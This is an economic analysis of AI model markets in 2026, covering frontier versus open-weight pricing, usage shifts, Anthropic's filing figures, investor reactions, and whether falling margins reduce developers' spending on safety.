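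The result depends heavily on the choice of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. These filters make sense for comparing models of similar ability, and the two models had similar overall scores (749 and 800). But the filters exclude every flagship, so the comparison can't show what a buyer would save by switching from a frontier model. Filtering by token price could also exclude a model with expensive tokens that needs very few of them.

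AISI used older flagships for comparison instead and got a very different result. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, a saving of 98%. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, a saving of 60%. AISI's tasks differ from CAISI's, but the choice of reference model probably explains most of the difference in results. Opus 4.5 reflects what a frontier developer charged for that level of ability in late 2025, while GPT-5.4 mini reflects what an American developer charged for something similar a few months later. A buyer today can choose either an older flagship or a newer small model, and the cheaper of the two limits how much V4 Pro saves.

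Both comparisons include only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out the money spent on failures. On AISI's simulated network, K3 would need ten attempts on average for one complete success, while a model that succeeds seven times in ten would need about 1.4. To be cheaper per success, K3 would have to cost less than a seventh as much per attempt, and the difference in token price alone is much too small for that.

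### Open models and the low-cost end of the market

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run entire benchmarks on models across the market at dates from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider offered. They then looked for models on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model was both cheaper and more accurate.

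On GPQA Diamond, as of November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the low-cost and middle parts of that frontier, while the end with the fewest errors was mostly closed models. A buyer with a small budget would usually have done best with an open model, and a buyer who wanted the best answers would usually have needed a closed one. This fits the split market that Matsuoka and Lambert describe, but the data are a year old and come from a single science benchmark. They also show only which models were the best value, not which ones people bought.

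Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the newest frontier models rose three- to 18-fold. Better models need more computation and write more tokens while reasoning.

Only part of the fall in price came from competition. Hosts of open-weight models have little room for a markup, so Gundlach and colleagues take the fall in open-model prices as a measure of technical progress, and treat any faster fall in closed-model prices as a sign of shrinking margins. Closed-model prices fell slightly faster, but algorithmic progress, which they estimate at about threefold a year, contributed more than either competition or cheaper hardware. The method would understate the effect of competition if open-model hosts had also cut their margins during the period.

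### Where the substitute is close

Trailing models come closest to frontier models on questions with short, checkable answers. In CAISI's tests they trail by about five points on graduate-level science and by one or two on competition maths. The pattern was already visible in late 2025, when CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking within a point of GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test, though it solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Close scores partly understate the gap, because a test on which every good model scores over 95% can't show which is better, but this doesn't matter to a buyer whose work is as easy as the test.

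Routine programming comes next. The gap on bug fixing is about 12 points, but a programmer who reviews every change will catch many of the failures, and running the software's tests will catch others. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, found K3 about as good in coding sessions as the best public models of early 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind on the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. It says either kind of model will do for jobs under eight hours. That is too generous, because the underlying data, from the research group METR, give the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time, so a buyer should expect many failures near that limit.

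Trailing models are much weaker substitutes for frontier models on long unsupervised work, unfamiliar problems and hacking. Visual and spatial reasoning may be another weak area, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a seven-month lag on a test based on photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Under the price-ceiling formula, if each failure costs $100, GPT-5.5 would be worth about $4 more per task than GLM-5.2 on work like the GPQA science questions, and $31 more on work like the hacking challenges.

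Heavy users seem to notice a difference between frontier and trailing models even where benchmarks don't show one. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own set of agent benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software around it. Mowshowitz says that for a large share of his tokens he would pay ten times as much for Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol as for the previous tier of American models. These people use models intensively for their work, and a company that uses them to sort invoices has no reason to share their preferences.

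A trailing model's lag stops mattering for a job of fixed difficulty once the model can do that job reliably. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities when Epoch AI used it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. This is also why regulators care about models well short of the frontier.

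## What happened to frontier prices and revenues in 2026

Between June and September 2026, OpenAI cut the input price of its small model by 90% and doubled the input price of its flagship. Anthropic kept its top list price at $10/$50 until November but made its mid-range models cheaper. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists most of the changes by date. The last column of the table shows the price of cached input, which is text the model has recently processed and is given again.

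| Tier | Date | Model | Input / output | Cached input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 |
| | 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.02 |
| | 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.01 |
| Middle | 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $0.20 |
| | 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $0.50 |
| | 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.20 |
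| | 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.20 |
| | 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.10 |
| Top | June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $1.00 |
| | 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $0.50 |
| | 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, new price | $4 / $20 | $0.40 |
| | 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $0.25 |
| | 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $1.00 |
| | November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.20 |

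GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's most powerful model until Astra came out, and later versions of Sol became its mid-range models. OpenAI's flagship cost five times as much per token as its small model in June, and 100 times as much by late September.

Open-weight prices didn't fall along with frontier prices. DeepSeek launched V4 Flash in April at $0.14/$0.28 and now charges $0.22/$0.66 off-peak. GPT-6 Luna is therefore cheaper than V4 Flash from DeepSeek, but not cheaper than V4 Flash from Doubleword. In July, GLM-5.2 cost $1.40/$4.40 and Kimi K3 cost $3/$15.

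Costs fell more for coding agents than list prices suggest, because these agents reread the whole conversation at every step. Woolf estimates that cached input makes up 96–99% of their cost, and that Fable 5.1's lower price for cached input therefore cut their bills by 70–75%. The 96–99% figure is more plausible as a share of tokens than as a share of cost. If the remaining tokens are split evenly between new input and output, Fable 5.1 costs 33% less than Fable 5 when 96% of tokens are cached, and 58% less when 99% are.

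By the same calculation, Fable 5.2 costs 47–66% less than Fable 5, although its list price is only 20% lower. Matsuoka treated a flagship price cut of more than 30% as a warning sign that frontier prices had started to follow mass-market prices. The cut in Fable's list price is below that threshold, but the drop in the real price for a coding agent is above it.

### Why prices fell

Competition from cheap trailing models, rivalry between frontier developers and lower running costs could each explain these cuts. OpenAI's July announcement is the most useful test of these explanations, because the company treated three models differently on the same day. It cut the price of Luna by 80% and that of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, to $2/$12, but left Sol's price unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cuts came only three weeks after the models launched, whereas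 price cuts often take months.

In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI credits efficiency gains for the lower prices. It says Sol helped rewrite the software that runs its models, which helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that Sol's experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, together they lower the running cost by about 30% (0.80 / 1.15 = 0.70). With those savings, Luna's new price would cover its running cost only if that cost was previously less than 29% of the old price.

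OpenAI also mentions better routing and other improvements without giving figures, so Luna's costs may have fallen further. But efficiency gains shared by all three models would justify similar price cuts for all three. OpenAI instead cut prices most where cheap substitutes were closest, as Goldstein and Salib's argument implies.

The running cost per request also depends on how many people use a model. A model generates text one token at a time, and the hardware has to read the model from memory for each token. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains that providers batch requests so that one expensive read serves many customers, and that a price cut without better hardware or utilisation reduces gross margin. A big cut can therefore partly pay for itself if it attracts enough requests to fill the batches, because fuller batches lower the cost of each request.

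A chart in OpenAI's announcement compares models by quality and cost per task. Woolf notes that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at its old price. The chart is the most direct evidence for pressure from cheap followers, because OpenAI evidently expected customers to compare the two models. However, it is marketing material, and the timing fits poorly with this explanation, since V4 Pro had been on sale since April and Luna's launch price already lost to it. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* adds that the new price also put Luna in direct competition with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

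The evidence that cheap trailing models influenced prices is weaker for Sonnet 5. Liu attributed Anthropic's decision to keep the model's launch price of $2/$10 to Chinese competition. But Anthropic announced the decision on 10 August, 11 days after OpenAI had cut Terra to almost the same price, so competition from another frontier developer explains it at least as well.

In September, frontier developers undercut expensive models before any open-weight model had caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September at $10/$50. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5, which Woolf considers better, at $4/$20. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September at $2/$10, and Woolf found that it performed comparably to Astra, which had come out 26 days earlier at five times the price. By Raschka's count, an open-weight model took 64 days to roughly match Fable 5.1, and by then the price of that level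 of capability had already fallen by 60–80%.

Frontier developers may have cut prices because they expected followers to arrive soon. Wendling and Tenn's drug study makes this less likely, since the first generic seller in a large market waited until competitors had entered before cutting its price. Rivalry between frontier developers is a more plausible explanation, although Anthropic and OpenAI announced Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on the same day, so neither announcement can have been a reaction to the other. A week later, OpenAI lowered Sol's cached price to 5% of its input price, the same ratio as Anthropic's. Lower costs also played a part, since Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needed less computing power to serve than Opus 5.

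Cheap trailing models therefore probably influenced the price of Luna more than any other price in the table. Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic better explains prices in the middle tier. Lower running costs made the price cuts affordable, but a seller without competitors could have kept the savings.

### Where the usage went

OpenRouter's customers moved quickly to cheaper models in the first half of 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy, estimates how much of the platform's traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

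| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models from the four US developers | Their share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Closed models took nearly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens from May to September 2025, but that figure no longer describes the platform. The four developers' traffic almost tripled in the six months when their share fell sharply, so followers mostly won new usage. Matsuoka found that Anthropic was still earning far more per token in late May, so followers won a smaller share of revenue than of tokens.

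The average cost per token at Vercel, a company that resells access to many models through a single gateway, fell to 43.3% of its April level by October, according to Woolf, but its customers' total spending rose. The fall in average cost reflects both price cuts and customers' moves to cheaper models, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

Both platforms attract developers who want to switch models easily, and OpenRouter's data exclude direct contracts and subscriptions. The drop from 62% to 23% is therefore good evidence about buyers who can switch easily, but it probably overstates switching in the market as a whole.

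Examples from individual companies are mixed. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save several million dollars. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI, another frontier developer, because Anthropic had launched a competing legal product, not because of price. Companies that switch are more newsworthy than companies that stay, so these anecdotes can't show how common switching is.

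### How fast a model loses its market

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks 358 model versions on OpenRouter weekly from February 2024 to October 2026. A version is a fixed set of weights with a release date. It can't wear out, so if it loses revenue share, buyers must have found something they prefer.

A typical frontier version, meaning one in the top tenth for capability when it was released, lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Its revenue in dollars fell less because OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. The median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than just after launch. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, that version's revenue would have fallen 67–78%.

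The study explains these losses with a standard economic model of choice. Each buyer picks the version that offers the best combination of capability and price, allowing for random differences in taste. This leads to an equation for each version's share of tokens:

log (version's share / outside share) = θ × capability − λ × log (price) + other features

The outside share is the traffic of free services, community variants and small models that lack benchmark scores. Capability is based on benchmarks and measured in standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues estimate the weight that buyers give to capability (θ) at 2.74 and the weight they give to price (λ) at 0.69. A version that is one standard deviation more capable therefore gets about 15 times the share (e^2.74), whereas halving a version's price multiplies its share by only 1.6 (2^0.69).

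The frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year. On these estimates, a model six months behind would have to cost about an eighth as much as the frontier model to win the same share. Frontier developers could then charge a large premium, but the estimate of λ, which measures buyers' sensitivity to price, is doubtful. It implies that a typical model would earn more revenue at a higher price, in which case sellers should have charged more. Expensive models probably have advantages that the data don't capture, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Other methods in the paper put λ as high as about 2. If λ is 1.87, the follower could win the same share at about half the frontier model's price.

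The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge how Luna's price cut affected revenue. At a λ of 0.69, charging 80% less would triple Luna's usage and lower its revenue by about 39%. At 1.87, usage would rise 20-fold and revenue would quadruple, provided Luna's market share stayed small. Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter by tokens in mid-August, according to Sacra, but this ranking doesn't measure the cut's effect on OpenAI's revenue.

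### What takes a frontier model's share

Zhang and colleagues then worked out which models gained the share that 28 frontier versions lost in their first year. Newer versions from other developers took 84% of it. The same developer's newer versions took 14%, or about a third if buyers prefer to stay with the same developer. Price changes on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. The figures are imprecise because there are so few versions, but newer rivals remain the main cause of the loss in nearly all of the paper's checks.

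The study may understate the effect of price competition, because it counts a cheap new model's gains under newer rivals even when buyers chose the model for its price. It also finds that the price of a given capability fell by 71% a year, mostly because new models offered more for the money. Developers rarely change the price of a model already on sale, so the cuts to Luna and Sol are unusual.

The 84% figure also doesn't distinguish cheap followers from frontier rivals. The study counts a buyer who leaves Claude for DeepSeek V4 Pro the same way as one who leaves for GPT-6 Sol.

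A separate calculation comes closer to measuring the effect of open-weight models. If every closed developer stopped improving while open-weight models kept advancing at the frontier's usual pace, a closed version would lose about 41% of its share in a year. That is a loss of about 0.53 log points, calculated as θ times the open-weight share times the yearly advance (2.74 × 0.19 × 1.03). If other closed developers also kept pace, the loss would be 2.78 log points, or 94%.

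That estimate could be too low or too high. In the theory, the 19% is the share of open-weight models sold at running cost, but the figure in the data is the outside share, which leaves out the paid versions of leading open-weight models. If the open-weight share were really 50%, the same formula would give a yearly loss of 76%. But followers that learn from frontier models through distillation would probably slow down if the frontier stopped moving, so assuming that they keep advancing overstates the loss.

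Over the period studied, the best open-weight version narrowed its capability gap with the frontier by about 0.36 standard deviations. In the model, narrowing it by the same amount again would raise the open-weight share of usage from 19% to about 39%. The share of each of the three leading closed developers would fall from about 27% to 20%, a loss of about a quarter of its usage, without any change in its own models.

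Buyers who care most about capability are also the quickest to switch models. One frontier version's share of programming, which is half of OpenRouter's classified usage, halved in nine weeks, while its share of translation didn't fall. This supports Lambert's view that programmers will pay for the best model, but they pay that premium to whichever developer has the best model that month.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that a model version has to earn its value within about four months. A developer's position lasts longer because the developer carries data, methods and pretrained models into later releases. This advantage loses roughly 40–50% of its value a year. A company can therefore stay in the lead by releasing new models regularly, even though no single model leads for long.

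### Revenues and margins

Anthropic's planned stock-market listing produced the best financial accounts available for any frontier developer. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added third-quarter results. The table uses figures from the filing as reported by Nolan and Sacra. The first-quarter operating result and the compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

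| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | | 19% | 15% |

Compute spending here covers more than serving customers, so these figures don't show the gross margin. The adjusted margin excludes donations and stock-based pay.

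According to the filing, lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so these price cuts cost the company about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had.

That matters more for profit than for revenue. With the same usage and no price cuts, the adjusted margin would have been about 18% instead of 15%, close to the second quarter's 19%. This calculation overstates the harm from the price cuts because it ignores the extra usage they brought in. Anthropic blames the fall mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity. Both explanations can be true, because rapid growth can raise margins while more expensive capacity and lower prices reduce them.

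The third quarter included only the beginning of the September price cuts. Opus 5.5 was on sale for nine days of the quarter and Fable 5.1 for 30.

Cheap trailing models threaten the kind of sale that brings in most of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra reports that usage-based payments made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that about 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year accounted for 74% of revenue over the previous 12 months. Yet existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Some may have moved part of their work elsewhere, but there is no sign that large customers as a group were leaving.

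Growth did slow, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. He says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Fable had problems over how it retained data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Astra can explain only a little of the slowdown, because it came out four weeks before the quarter ended. His explanation is a judgement, but it emphasises frontier competition more than cheap models.

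OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in the autumn. Press reports attribute this mainly to the poor reception of GPT-6 Sol and to competition from other frontier developers. Woolf calls the model a dud, and OpenAI replaced it after a week. The price cuts may also have reduced revenue, because customers who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor paid half as much per token.

The two companies' revenues are hard to compare because they count sales through cloud companies differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the example of a customer who buys $1 of tokens from a cloud partner. Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its cut of about 20 cents. Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger and its percentage margins smaller.

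### What investors feared

Stock prices are another way to see who loses when a strong follower appears. Taboga compares the market's reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. For each release, he chose a short period when, according to market commentary, investors had reacted, and measured the change in closing prices from the first day to the last. He used 24–27 January 2025 for R1 and 15–17 July 2026 for K3.

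| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | −35.1% |

The overall falls were almost identical, but they hit different companies. R1 cost less than a twentieth as much per token as OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia fell most. That fear proved wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026, from $44 billion to $82 billion.

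Kimi K3 offered a much smaller saving. Running a full set of benchmarks with it cost 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than with Fable 5, but more than three times as much as with GLM-5.2. It was also the slowest of the six models compared. Taboga concludes that investors saw K3 as adding one more credible supplier at an existing price. Shares in Z.ai and MiniMax fell most because the two companies sold similar models and had little other business. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses besides their models, fell by only about 1%.

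Similarly, when another company starts selling a generic drug, the prices of the other generics fall much more than the brand's. Futures for Anthropic even fell by less than the Nasdaq 100.

The evidence is weak, as Taboga stresses. Both periods were during earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He doesn't adjust the returns for overall market movements or try to isolate the effect of either release. The prices for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin. Two events can't establish a general rule. But the fall in chip stocks and the fighting can't easily explain why Z.ai's shares fell 35% while the market fell 3%.

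K3's release shows why a strong follower might do limited damage to frontier developers. Moonshot soon paused new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one. K3 had ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Eight days later, Anthropic released Opus 5, which took first place.

### How far this resembles the drug market

Prices in 2026 separated as segmentation predicts. Buyers who wanted the best model still paid $8/$40 or $10/$50, while buyers who only needed a competent one could pay cents. OpenAI's flagship price rose as cheap models improved, much as brand-name drug prices rose after generics entered the market, a pattern known as the generic competition paradox. In this comparison, Luna corresponds to an authorised generic, the cheaper version of a drug sold with the brand owner's permission.

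But while loyal drug patients keep paying for the same molecule, AI buyers abandon an old frontier model within months, and the price of what it could do falls sharply. OpenAI says that Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier for roughly 6% of the cost per task. If so, a frontier developer itself cut the price of that capability by about 94% in a year.

Each new product therefore earns the premium in turn, as in the drug industry, but AI models don't have years of legal protection. About three weeks after releasing Fable 5.1, its developer began selling a better model for less than half the price.

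Revenue differs even more. A brand drug usually loses most of its revenue once generics arrive, whereas Anthropic cut prices, lost share on OpenRouter and still took in 12 times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier. Brand drug companies don't see that kind of growth in demand, because the number of people with a condition such as high blood pressure rises much more slowly.

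## Whether lower margins reduce spending on safety

Anthropic's revenue grew as its prices fell, so cheap trailing models haven't yet reduced the income that funds its safety work. They could still reduce safety investment by thinning margins, which leaves less of each dollar of revenue after running costs. They could also shorten the time a lab can charge premium prices, so that each week of testing before release costs it a larger share of its premium revenue.

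Some writers expect both pressures to reduce spending on safety. Others expect safety work to continue because customers pay for it, because it costs little compared with training, or because law and liability force companies to do it regardless of profit.

### The case for a squeeze

Much of the benefit of safety work goes to people who don't pay for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

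*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several economic models that treat this as a race. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) showed how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. In their model, the winner is the developer with the highest capability after subtracting its safety effort. A leader that is 0.3 units ahead of a rival making no safety effort can therefore put up to 0.3 units into safety without falling behind. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, so does that limit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts spending towards speed.

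These race models fit rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google better than competition from cheap followers. An AI model that stays six months behind never wins the race and can only make winning less profitable, which might even weaken the leaders' incentive to hurry.

A collapse in prices could also hurt safety research outside the companies. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that competition from open models could leave leading developers unable to justify their investments. If the bubble burst, many funders would leave and talented young people would avoid the field. The essay's scepticism about AI progress has held up poorly, but its argument about funding doesn't depend on it, because donors could leave in a crash even if the technology kept improving.

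### What a week of delay costs

Dean Ball made the argument about time in June 2026, when the US government was restricting access to some frontier models, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that developers recover a significant fraction of their training costs in the few months after release. Competitors then catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay eats into the time a developer has to earn its money back. Ball had an interest in this conclusion, because OpenAI had just hired him as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

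Suppose a model earns the same premium each week for 26 weeks and none afterwards. Losing four of those weeks to more testing would cost 4/26 of the total premium, or about 15%. If followers cut the 26 weeks to 13, the same four weeks of testing would cost 4/13, or about 31%.

This assumes that followers catch up on the same date whenever the developer releases its model, which is fair for a rival that relies on its own research. But a follower that learns from the released model, for instance by distillation, can't start until the model is out. If it needs 26 weeks from release, a one-week delay makes the premium window start and end a week later, without shortening it. Real followers do some of both, so the loss depends on how much a later release delays them.

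| How long a week's delay holds up followers | Premium lost, 26-week window | Premium lost, 13-week window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| Half a week | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| A full week | 0% | 0% |

Even in the last row, the developer gets its money a week later. If capital costs it 15% a year, the delay costs it about 0.3% of that money.

Income is also rarely spread evenly over time. If weekly income halves every 12 weeks, the first week of a 26-week window brings in 7% of the total and the last week under 2%. A delay therefore costs the developer much more if it loses the early weeks, when nobody else has a comparable model, than if it loses only the last ones. The developer also keeps selling its previous model during a delay. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026, but a week's delay to one model would have cost it only a fraction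 of that.

Ball's argument is therefore strongest when the competitor is another frontier developer. OpenAI doesn't wait for Anthropic's release before finishing its own model, and in September, new models from frontier developers undercut Fable 5.1 and Astra within weeks. Cheap followers that depend on distillation put less pressure on testing time than his description implies.

*The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports a broader claim that Ball made in July. He argued that open-weight models spread AI about as fast as closed ones but slow progress at the frontier, because investors won't pay for expensive training runs if a free model soon matches the result. He thought governments might end up as the only funders of frontier models. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, replied that wider use of AI is also a form of acceleration.

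Slower frontier progress, which Ball presents as a drawback, could benefit safety because researchers would have longer to study each generation of models before the next one arrived. So if cheap trailing models led frontier developers to cut spending on capability and safety by the same percentage, the risk wouldn't necessarily rise.

### The case that safety survives thin margins

Some safety work also improves the product. A bank won't give an AI agent access to customer accounts if a malicious email can trick the agent into making a transfer, so a developer that fixes this weakness wins business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, and that this investment is hard to separate from product improvement.

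The same paper argues that frontier developers neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks. Customers have little reason to pay for this research. A company that buys an AI coding tool gains almost nothing from making a global disaster slightly less likely, since its competitors and everyone else gain just as much. Lower margins should therefore threaten this research more than work on leaks, false answers and hijacked agents.

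Commercial success could also spread good practice. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* sets out Anthropic's "race to the top" argument that a safety-minded company at the frontier can hire the best researchers and show rivals practices worth copying. But this argument requires the company to stay at the frontier, which gives it a reason to limit any precaution that would make it fall behind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that developers instead collaborate on safety research, which would also let them share the cost.

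Safety work may be cheap enough to survive a fall in margins. A hypothetical safety budget of $1 billion a year would be about 2.5% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic also has ample cash at the moment. Mowshowitz reads its stock-market filing as showing that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. The revenue it lost to lower prices in the third quarter was less than half a percent of its cash.

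Anthropic has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which makes that cushion smaller than it looks. Safety researchers also compete with paying customers for chips, so when chips are short, the company gives up revenue whenever it uses them for safety experiments.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. An independent trust can generally elect a majority of its directors. This structure allows Anthropic to give up profit for safety but doesn't set a minimum safety budget. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. Anthropic would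 accept embedded evaluators, one part of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier", on its own, but would adopt the rest only if the whole industry did.

Liability gives a developer a reason to spend on safety even when customers don't care, but that reason is weaker when the company has less to lose. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $100 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, which is the most it would pay to remove the risk if it cared only about profit. If price erosion halved the company's value, the figure would fall to $500 million. Lower margins can therefore weaken the incentive that liability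 creates to prevent the worst accidents, though they may not affect the incentive to prevent ordinary ones.

### A model in which open weights leave safety investment unchanged

A company that cares only about profit should spend on safety until an extra dollar of spending brings in only a dollar. Lower profits don't change how much it should spend unless they also change what that extra dollar brings in, or leave the company unable to pay. Tsoy (2026) works this out formally in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*.

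The model has one provider, which sells access to a language model, and at least two firms that use it in competing products. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then pays in fines or lost reputation. The payoffs are:

- Provider's profit = access fees − running costs − its safety spending
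- Firm's profit = sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − its own safety spending

The provider moves first and chooses how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee, decides how much safety training to add, and finally decides how much to produce. Both kinds of investment take the form of training examples. The accident cost per unit of output is

b / (k + n^ρ)^β

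where k is the number of examples the firm adds and n is the number the provider supplies. The exponent ρ is below one because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. β measures how quickly accidents fall as examples accumulate, and b measures how expensive they are.

A firm adds examples until the total reaches the level it prefers, and adds none if the provider has already exceeded that level. In the main version, the provider bears no accident costs. It invests because firms will pay more for a safer model, but it gets only part of the extra value, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Firms together generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants to take sales from its rivals by being safer.

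Open-weight models enter through the bargaining. In simplified form, the provider's fee above running costs is

share × (value of the provider's model − value of the firm's best alternative)

Suppose the provider has ten customers and splits the difference equally with each. Its model is worth $100 to each customer, or $120 with extra safety work that costs the provider $80 in total.

| Best alternative | Fee without the safety work | Fee with it | Total gain from ten customers |
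| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | $50 | $60 | $100 |
| Open-weight model worth $70 | $15 | $25 | $100 |
| Open-weight model that copies half the safety gain | $15 | $20 | $50 |
| Open-weight model worth $110 | $0 | $5 | $50 |

In the second row, the open-weight model has cut the provider's fees by more than half, but the safety work still brings in $100 and costs $80, so the provider makes the same decision as before. This illustrates Tsoy's result that the alternative lowers the fee without reducing the amount by which safety raises it.

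Tsoy assumes that the open-weight model behaves like the provider's model apart from the provider's extra safety training. This is false, since CAISI's tests show that leading open-weight models are considerably weaker on difficult tasks. But the error doesn't affect the result much, because a weaker open model is a worse alternative, which lets the provider charge more without changing the gain from safety work.

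The result does not hold if the open model improves whenever the provider's does. In the third row, the follower copies half the safety improvement, perhaps by training on the provider's answers. The open model is now worth $80 and the provider's gain from the improvement falls to $50, so the provider no longer does the safety work. The result also fails in the fourth row, where the open model is already better value than the provider's basic model.

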